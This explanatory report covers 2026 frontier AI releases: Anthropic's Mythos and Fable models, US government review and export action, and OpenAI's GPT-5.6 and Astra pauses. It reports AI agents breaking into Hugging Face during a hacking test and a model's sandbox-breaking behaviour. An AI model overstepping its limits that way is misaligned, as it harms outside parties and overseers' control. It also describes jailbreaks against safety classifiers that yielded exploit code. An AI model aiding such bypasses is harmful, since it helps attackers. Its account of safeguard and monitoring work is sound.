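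The 11 launch partners were three large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Most of them make or run software and hardware that many other organisations depend on, rather than specialising in security. The more than 40 other organisations that received access also make or run such systems. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services, so they had a commercial as well as a defensive interest in the programme.

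Participants could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic expected them to look for flaws in their own code, test finished programs without seeing the source, secure laptops and other devices, and carry out authorised attacks on their own systems. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, enough at list prices for 800 billion output tokens if participants spent nothing on input. Anthropic's own cost of providing the credits may have been quite different. The company also donated $4 million in cash to open-source security: $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

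Anthropic supported its case with results. It reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Three of its examples had already received repairs:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it
- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem
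- several flaws in the core of Linux, which the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine.

Most of the other flaws had not yet been fixed, and describing them would have helped attackers. For many of these, Anthropic instead published a cryptographic hash of its description, a short string of characters calculated from the text. Nobody can work out the text from the hash. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can check that it produces the same hash. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by 7 April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without help.

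In the announcement, Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned and the repairs it could disclose. It planned to work with security organisations on recommendations for handling flaws in future, including how to sort and repair them automatically. It suggested that an independent body might take over such work in the longer term.

Anthropic disclosed in April that it had also been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials, which its March statement had not mentioned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, cited Axios as reporting that the company had privately warned senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks in 2026 much more likely. The public had first read this warning in a draft that Anthropic did not mean to release.

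Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations. This brought the total to about 200. On 6 October, Anthropic made Glasswing part of a standing trusted access programme, which has three levels and is open to applications from security teams.

### The fall in cybersecurity shares

Investors reacted on Friday 27 March, the first trading day after the story. Sharecast's *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026) gave these falls as of 15:15 GMT, while the US market was open:

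| Company | Fall |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | 5.4% |
| Palo Alto Networks | 5.5% |
| Zscaler | 5.6% |
| Netskope | 6.3% |
| Tenable | 8.3% |

Financial Express' *What is Anthropic Claude Mythos?* reported slightly larger losses, with about $14.5 billion in market value lost across just four companies. Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike accounted for about $13 billion of that. For the sector as a whole, Financial Express reported that a cybersecurity fund run by Global X fell by a little over 2.7%, while Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, citing Bloomberg on the investment site Oninvest, reported that the same fund fell 6.1%. Sharecast gave no figure for the wider market that day, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to the leak.

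Investors feared that an AI model that finds flaws cheaply might replace some of the products cybersecurity companies sell. The same worry had already pushed the companies' shares down in February, when Anthropic launched a tool for checking code. Investors also feared that hackers might use the new model to get past existing defences. This second fear is a poor reason to sell, since more dangerous attackers should increase demand for protection. Joe Taigai, a fund manager, made this point to Bloomberg, though his funds held shares in several of the companies.

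The investment bank Berenberg called the broader sell-off harsh. It reasoned that Anthropic's existing security tool helps developers avoid flaws while they write code, a segment it put at about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market, while firms like Palo Alto Networks protect systems that are already running. This was a reasonable reading of the older tool but underestimated Mythos, which according to Anthropic could also find flaws in finished software and build working attacks on them. Berenberg had little information about Mythos because Anthropic had confirmed an advance in cybersecurity without describing it, and the strongest claims came from a draft the company would not discuss in detail.

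Less than two weeks later, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing. If the spokesperson had said on 26 March that defenders would get the model first, investors would have had confirmation from the company as well as the line in the leaked file. It is impossible to say whether that would have made the fall smaller, because Fortune had already quoted the line.

### The June launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

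On 9 June, nine weeks after declining to make Mythos Preview generally available, Anthropic launched a public model of the same class. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) highlighted how quickly the company had moved from a model too disruptive for any existing safeguards to a public version.

Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had the full set of safeguards and was available to anyone. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected these organisations to find it comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Anthropic therefore kept its word not to release Mythos Preview itself, but the public received a model of about the same underlying strength.

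The difference lies in classifiers, separate AI systems that examine requests. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user is told of the switch. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious and accepted that they would catch harmless requests, but in early data more than 95% of sessions had no switch.

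Anthropic wrote that it made the change because it had improved the safeguards over the previous months and they were "now robust enough for a general release". As evidence, it reported that outsiders in a bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for finding faults, spent over 1,000 hours without discovering a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any request. An unnamed external partner also tried harmful cyber requests together with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the single requests. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

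Anthropic also wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and expensive enough for the company to notice and stop them before people used them on a large scale. To help, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

These are substantial measures, but it's hard to judge from outside whether they met the condition Anthropic set in April. It wrote then that it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, but it published no test for them to pass, so it judged for itself whether they were "robust enough". It also planned to try the safeguards first on an Opus model that posed less risk. The June announcement suggests that it did, since it singles out Opus 4.6 as lacking safeguards that block cyber requests.

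Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also cost 60% less than Mythos Preview, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Prices don't show how much Anthropic spends to run a model, but a cut of that size fits the draft's condition that the model should become much more efficient before a general release. Computing capacity was still short, so Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscriptions only until 22 June, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had more capacity. Anthropic openly gave this business reason for limiting access, separate from its security reason for withholding Mythos 5.

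Three days after the launch, a US export-control order led Anthropic to suspend both models, which it later restored. It continued to offer Fable publicly and restrict Mythos. On 1 September, it made Fable 5.1 generally available but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By November, the company was loosening the classifiers. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, and Anthropic maintained that the safeguards were as strong as before.

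### Quick confirmation and the "human error" explanation

Anthropic could hardly have denied the story, because Fortune and two researchers had the document. By answering at once, it got its own words into the first report. Fortune used the spokesperson's phrase "step change" in its headline, and Techzine, The Decoder and Financial Express all quoted the statement. The company also avoided saying anything it would have to take back in April, which is hard to do when a reporter is waiting for an answer and the plans are unfinished.

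Fortune, Techzine and The Decoder quoted Anthropic's statement, but they also quoted the leaked draft's warning that such models could outpace defenders. Cybersecurity shares fell the day after Fortune's story. For twelve days, the only detailed public account of the danger was the draft, which Anthropic had confirmed only in outline. Anthropic could have added a sentence about defenders to its statement without revealing anything Fortune didn't already have. But it may still have been negotiating with partners, and a promise about who would get the model could have been premature.

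The spokesperson blamed both "human error" and "an issue with one of our external CMS tools", which shifts part of the blame to a supplier. Both can be true, but "human error" is an incomplete explanation because the system made every upload public by default. Employees had to remember to hide each confidential file, and sooner or later somebody would forget. More importantly, Anthropic's quoted statements don't explain why it kept announcements of its most sensitive model in a system with that default.

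The description of the files as drafts "considered for publication" is also incomplete. It fits the Mythos announcement but hardly fits an image about someone's parental leave. Nothing that Pauwels or Paz described contradicts the assurance that the leak did not involve customer data or AI systems. Outsiders could not check the claim that Anthropic's AI tools played no part in the leak. It was natural to ask about this because the company boasts of automating much of its own software development.

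Commentators enjoyed the irony that a security warning had leaked through a security lapse. Futurism joked that it hoped the new model had not been in charge of protecting the company's blog. The joke is fair to a point, but the leak exposed only information, and the unauthorised access to Mythos itself in April was a more serious failure.

In its statements in Fortune, Anthropic also did not say how long the store had been open or who else had downloaded files from it. The drafts were circulating by 27 March, which suggests that other people had copies. If the company kept records of requests to the store, it could have found out how many, and whether anyone had downloaded the Mythos draft before Fortune did.

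## What happened when the US government asked for a staged release?

In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own not to offer Mythos Preview to the public. Two months later the US government began to intervene in such decisions. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two models already on sale, and later that month it asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 with only a few customers. At the time, officials were still writing the review procedure that President Trump had called for in a 2 June executive order.

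### The executive order of 2 June

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defence against cyberattacks. Trump gave agencies 30 days to better protect government computers and to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. So the administration wanted some outsiders to have these models early, while keeping them from attackers.

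Another part of the order deals with the release of new models. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. By the same date, agencies had to design a voluntary framework with three options for developers:

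- They can ask the government whether a model they are developing counts as covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

In the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, who in turn get the model before the public. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), however, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, described them as coming before a "broader release". The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage may last, so a developer could give the government the full 30 days, keep the model with partners for several months and still comply.

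Trump's order also doesn't explain what should happen if officials find something alarming in a model, how the government and the developer should choose partners, or how a developer could appeal. It states that it creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

Under the order, nothing in the section on new models may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But the order preserves the powers agencies have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic.

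In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray called the order "voluntary in form" and the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. That slightly overstates the novelty, since Anthropic says its own pre-release testing with US government partners goes back nearly two years. The classified threshold and the government's role in choosing early users were new. Axios reported that the order was delayed for weeks because officials disagreed about how restrictive and how mandatory the programme should be.

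### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter barring every foreign national from both models. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter.

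The letter was an export control directive. Governments normally use export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology from going abroad, but US rules can also treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known time the US had used such powers in this way.

The directive would have let Americans keep using both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

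Anthropic complied and objected publicly the same day. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company had watched a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

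Anthropic also objected to the standard that the decision implied. No developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so if the government recalled products over a single narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is a strong argument if the government applied that standard. But the government hadn't publicly explained its standard, so Anthropic was responding to one it had inferred.

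Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wanted Congress to establish this power by law, with a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also pointed out that it had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The executive order encourages such early cooperation, but the company still received an order three days after release.

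Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave more of the background. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had reported the jailbreak. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned exploit code in its first statement.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the reported technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a large commercial interest in the outcome. The comparison also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and someone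 else might have taken the technique further.

The government let the models return in two steps. On 26 June, in a letter seen by Bloomberg, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, noted that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which would make sense if the government trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted filters on a public product.

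Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 to block the technique in Amazon's report, even though it maintained that the technique had only ever allowed routine defensive work. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The government's testers do not seem to have been very worried about the safeguards either. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that about the old safeguards, the technical case for the suspension is less clear. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and other agencies may have had different information.

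The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Reuters reported this first, citing one person, and Anthropic confirmed it within hours, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick also confirmed it on X, writing that the government had spent two weeks with Anthropic ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a set of US organisations and kept negotiating access for its other partners, including those abroad.

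By then, Anthropic had made several commitments to the government, some of which continued earlier work. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it would give officials earlier access to the model and its safeguards, and assign staff to work alongside the government's testers. It would also report serious jailbreaks quickly, share its reports on attackers before publishing them, and provide computing power for government research.

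Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Anthropic proposed four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would help in disputes like the one in June, when Anthropic thought the Amazon technique added almost nothing to existing tools, the government thought the risk justified an immediate ban, and there was no agreed measure to settle the matter.

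Anthropic's relations with the government may also have mattered. The company had been feuding for months with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. In the June talks, co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei kept in the background. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had reduced friction. The feud helps explain why critics worried about unequal treatment, though this doesn't show that it caused the order.

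### GPT-5.6 from the staff meeting to the public launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the request became public, and Altman discussed it at the White House in early June. A source told Axios that this cooperation began before Anthropic lost its models. OpenAI thought it might have to stagger the release, but it didn't expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 of them, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

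On Monday 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for vetted security specialists, to a level that rivalled Mythos. The White House raised no public objection, so Axios, in *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), wondered what had triggered the action against Anthropic. One possible reason is that anyone could use Fable 5, whereas OpenAI offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only to vetted users. But this doesn't explain the order against Mythos 5, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners.

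At a question-and-answer session on Wednesday 24 June, Altman told OpenAI's staff about the limited preview. He also spoke with Lutnick that day. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

On Thursday 25 June Altman repeated the plan in a memo and said he hoped for a general release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. The Information published its story the same day. Axios and Reuters then identified the two White House offices involved as the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the country's cyber defence, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. Axios's source said these offices had asked for the limit. Reuters said more loosely that the request grew out of talks with them, according to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout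 for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026).

At 6:48 that evening, Washington time, SiliconANGLE reported that neither OpenAI nor the White House had publicly commented. In a statement that neither confirms nor denies the request, a White House official told CNN that the administration continued "to collaborate with frontier AI labs" on shared approaches, as quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026). The date of the statement is unclear.

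On Friday 26 June OpenAI launched the preview and confirmed that the government had asked for it. OpenAI limited access to about 20 companies and expected to add more the following week. The Commerce Department letter that restored selected users' access to another company's model, Mythos 5, has the same date.

During the preview, CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. On Tuesday 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Reuters could not immediately verify this, and OpenAI, the White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately reply to it (*OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, 2026). Late that night OpenAI announced that it would release the models publicly on Thursday.

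OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, two weeks after Altman's memo. In a television interview that day, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials. He did not describe the changes, as Smillie (2026) noted in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*. The interview therefore does not show whether the government's review made the model harder to misuse or mainly changed the launch plan.

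### Who decided?

OpenAI and the White House described the government's role in several ways, with some statements about the customers in the preview and others about the public launch.

| Date | Speaker | About | Wording | Who decides, if taken literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | Altman, in his memo | Preview customers | The government would be "approving access customer by customer" | The government |
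| 26 June | OpenAI, in its public post | Preview customers | Partners' "participation has been shared with the government" | OpenAI, which informs the government |
| 26 June | OpenAI, relayed by Roytburg and Nolan | Preview customers | OpenAI shares names and the government gives feedback | OpenAI, after hearing the government's view |
| 7–8 July | A White House official | Public launch | "No such permission is required or granted" | The company |
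| 9 July | OpenAI, relayed by Smillie | Public launch | The government's leadership had given a green light | The government |

The public post is consistent with the memo, but also with OpenAI choosing the customers freely and sending officials a list. The "feedback" version falls between these two possibilities, since feedback can be advice or a veto. We would need to know whether the government ever rejected a name and whether OpenAI then excluded that customer, and none of these statements contains that information.

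Press reports support the memo's account. Axios wrote that the government had approved the participants, and Roytburg and Nolan reported that customers needed government clearance. OpenAI's surprise at having to seek approval for each customer also suggests that the government required more than a courtesy notice. But the outlets may all have relied on the memo or on people at OpenAI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent reports would be.

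Each speaker also had reasons to choose these words. Altman had to explain to staff why customers couldn't have a finished product, and the government's approval was a simple explanation. In public, OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, and "shared" fits that description better than "approved". The White House would have found it hard to reconcile admitting that it gave permission with an executive order that disclaims licensing.

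The White House official cited that order when disputing the "green light". The official called testing and meetings with government experts voluntary, and said decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". This describes the order fairly but leaves out the Commerce Department's directive, which in June 2026 prevented Anthropic from deciding who used its models.

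The statements are less contradictory if we separate legal power from practical power. OpenAI could probably have launched GPT-5.6 without breaking any law. But it had just seen the government force a rival to withdraw two models, and a similar order would have affected its own foreign customers. A company in that position may treat a request as a requirement, even if nobody threatens it.

### OpenAI's own reason for a phased release

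In its 26 June post, OpenAI gave reasons for a phased release besides the government's request. GPT-5.6 Sol had tested below the Critical threshold, but OpenAI was uncertain how much its tests could capture. It also cited the size of the advance over earlier models.

The two reasons are hard to reconcile. If the uncertainty justified a phased release, OpenAI should have wanted one even without the government's request. Yet it complained in the same post that the government's process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and defenders. Most likely, OpenAI would have accepted some staging but wanted more partners or a shorter wait. That fits its expectation that it might have to stagger the release without severe restrictions. If so, the government decided how narrow the preview was, but OpenAI already had some reason to hold one.

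OpenAI also planned to use the preview to have human testers attack the safeguards for about two more weeks and to find out how often the safeguards would block legitimate work. It could do some of this with 20 customers, although a larger and more varied group would have revealed more unnecessary blocks.

### The dispute over licensing

Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan argued that the government was creating a licensing system without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said the country had had an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power or public transparency". Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, had earlier accused the government of "repurposing existing legal authorities into what is effectively a backdoor licensing regime".

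Iwry's description fits Anthropic's case closely, because the Commerce Department applied export law to a product sold over the internet. The Next Web described the lifting of the controls as the end of a "licence requirement". The description fits GPT-5.6 less well, because the government did not publicly invoke any law against OpenAI. Ball's objection to the lack of rules applies to both cases, since neither company could look up what its model had to pass, how long a review might last or where to appeal.

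Without published criteria, officials can favour one company over another and outsiders will struggle to notice. Anthropic received a binding order after launch, while OpenAI received a request beforehand. The difference could reflect the Pentagon feud, but it could also reflect timing. The government already knew about GPT-5.6 when it acted against Anthropic, and asking for a delay is much easier before launch than after. Axios noted that OpenAI's preview was evidence against the idea that the government was singling Anthropic out.

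On 8 July, Elon Musk said his company was making its leading model, Grok 4.5, available to the public, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Here too, outsiders could not tell whether the model should have gone through the same steps as GPT-5.6, because there was no public threshold.

There is a reasonable case for the government's request. According to Axios's source, officials wanted to be sure that models as capable as Mythos had adequate safeguards. OpenAI was ready to launch in June, but the review framework wasn't due until August. The 13-day preview was a compromise between letting the launch go ahead without further review and asking OpenAI to wait more than a month for the framework. It also let some defenders use the model in the meantime.

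Altman approved of government testing "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next launch to go more smoothly. He said this on the day OpenAI got the launch it wanted, and the company would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. The GPT-5.6 review was fairly quick, but it is harder to judge whether it was fair or understandable, because the public doesn't know what CAISI looked for or what OpenAI changed.

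Secrecy about the tests is defensible too. If the government published the exact tasks and the passing score, foreign adversaries would learn what it worries about, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the government could publish time limits, the grounds for excluding a customer and a way to appeal without revealing the tasks or the passing score, so critics have a stronger case about the procedure than about the threshold.

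The dispute is also partly about who should have power over releases. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to stop dangerous ones, and after its models returned it again called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. This differs both from the view that the state should stay out and from the administration's position that everything is voluntary. A law could give companies more certainty, but it would impose the kind of binding control that Trump's order avoids. It would also be a marked change for an administration that, on its first day, scrapped a Biden-era requirement for companies to submit safety tests.

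### The unpublished review framework

By early August officials had finished the voluntary framework. The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers and other observers expected to read it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

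On 4 August the White House went through its AI model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only a select group of companies would know the details. Those at the meeting agreed to this, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The same day, Senate Democrats called the administration's handling of AI "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

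People briefed on the meetings told Axios some of the contents. They said a model counts as a covered frontier model if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. "State-of-the-art" had no clear definition. Defining it is difficult in practice as well as in law, because the best capability available changes every few months. A company may start training a model that would be exceptional today but ordinary by the time it launches.

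The framework leaves out open models. Review before release would matter more for these than for models that run on the developer's own servers, because developers can't recall published weights. The exclusion is understandable, since the framework depends on giving trusted partners access before everyone else, and a developer can't control who has access once it has published the weights. But this means the framework wouldn't cover an open model that reached the capability that led officials to intervene over GPT-5.6.

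In early August the administration had no plans to publish the framework, and the public did not know which models it covered or which partners would get them first. Large developers that attended the meeting knew the procedure they were agreeing to. A smaller company that had not seen the framework would find it harder to plan a launch, although under the June order it could ask the government whether its model was covered. Customers were worse off because they could not look up who would choose the trusted partners or on what grounds.

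## How have developers explained delayed and cancelled releases?

A year before officials finished their review framework, OpenAI had delayed an open model and given a reason that applies only to such models.

On 10 June 2025 Altman wrote on X that the model, whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, would arrive later in the summer instead of June. He explained that the company's researchers had done something "unexpected and quite amazing". On 11 July, with the launch planned for the following week, he postponed it again so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". He didn't know how long that would take, and pointed out that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back".

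OpenAI published the model on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. In an accompanying paper, its researchers described retraining the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They concluded that even this version stayed below High, the lower of the two thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI planned to keep the models it delayed in 2026 on servers it controlled, so it could no longer argue that a release would be irreversible. Instead, it cited the dangers of misuse by attackers and unauthorised actions by the models. Because of the danger of unauthorised actions, OpenAI also had to explain why it was slowing work inside the company.

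### Astra and the phrase "cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its work on an upcoming model called Astra. It gave the news to Axios first and published its own post the same day. The slowdown was already partly public because Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, had told the Black Hat security conference earlier that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

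In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained that tests from the past few days, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and write working exploits for them.
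- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

OpenAI responded by pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and better protection of its weights. OpenAI also began monitoring Astra's written reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks by itself. It promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

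OpenAI's post did not mention a later release date, but a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". Axios wrote more cautiously that a release "could be delayed", since nobody outside OpenAI knew when it had meant to launch the model. Unlike with GPT-5.6, OpenAI acted first and told the government.

Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra. The article said the delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April for a similar reason, but had not announced that it was slowing the model's development.

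### What the phrase committed OpenAI to

"Cannot rule out" is weaker than a finding that a model has reached the threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews a model's test results. It can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. On 7 August OpenAI was still testing Astra, which is closest to the case where the group asks for deeper research.

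OpenAI's duties grow as it becomes more certain about a model:

| OpenAI's view of the model | What the framework requires |
|---|---|
| It appears likely to cross a threshold | Start work on the safeguards for that threshold |
| OpenAI forecasts that it will reach Critical | Add safeguards and security controls during development, whatever the release plans |
| It has reached Critical in cybersecurity | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

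OpenAI's partial pause fits the first two rows, but whether it was enough depends on how one reads the third. If that row means a company should treat a model as Critical until it can show otherwise, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra until it had written the new standard. If it requires a halt only after a formal finding, OpenAI could continue the work that already had the extra controls. The second reading is closer to the text, but it gives a company some reason to delay the finding.

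The duty to halt is also weaker than it sounds, because it ends once OpenAI has *specified* suitable safeguards. A separate rule requires the safeguards to work well enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but sets no figure for how unlikely such harm must become. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision. Outsiders may test the model or the safeguards, but work can resume without their agreement.

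Even so, this was a firmer commitment than Anthropic's at the time. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew the promise in February. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. OpenAI's framework addresses the same worry by allowing it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but OpenAI must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI did not invoke this exception in its August and September posts on Astra.

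When OpenAI wrote the framework in April 2025, it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work.

### What stopped, and for how long

Reports of "a pause" at OpenAI that summer combined several interruptions that had different causes. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. Astra was not involved in the attack, but OpenAI changed how it trained and tested all its strongest models, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

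- OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It kept its largest planned run of such training on hold until 28 August. This run was for future versions of Astra.
- From 7 August it paused the Astra work that fell below the new security requirements. On 18 August "a significant number" of these tasks had still not resumed.

Fortune (2026) described the first of these as a two-week pause in "new model training", which sounds broader than OpenAI's description. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and test its safeguards.

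OpenAI had previously monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run and test in which a model used tools. According to Fortune, the company learned of the attack on Hugging Face a week after it happened. Under the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored activity.

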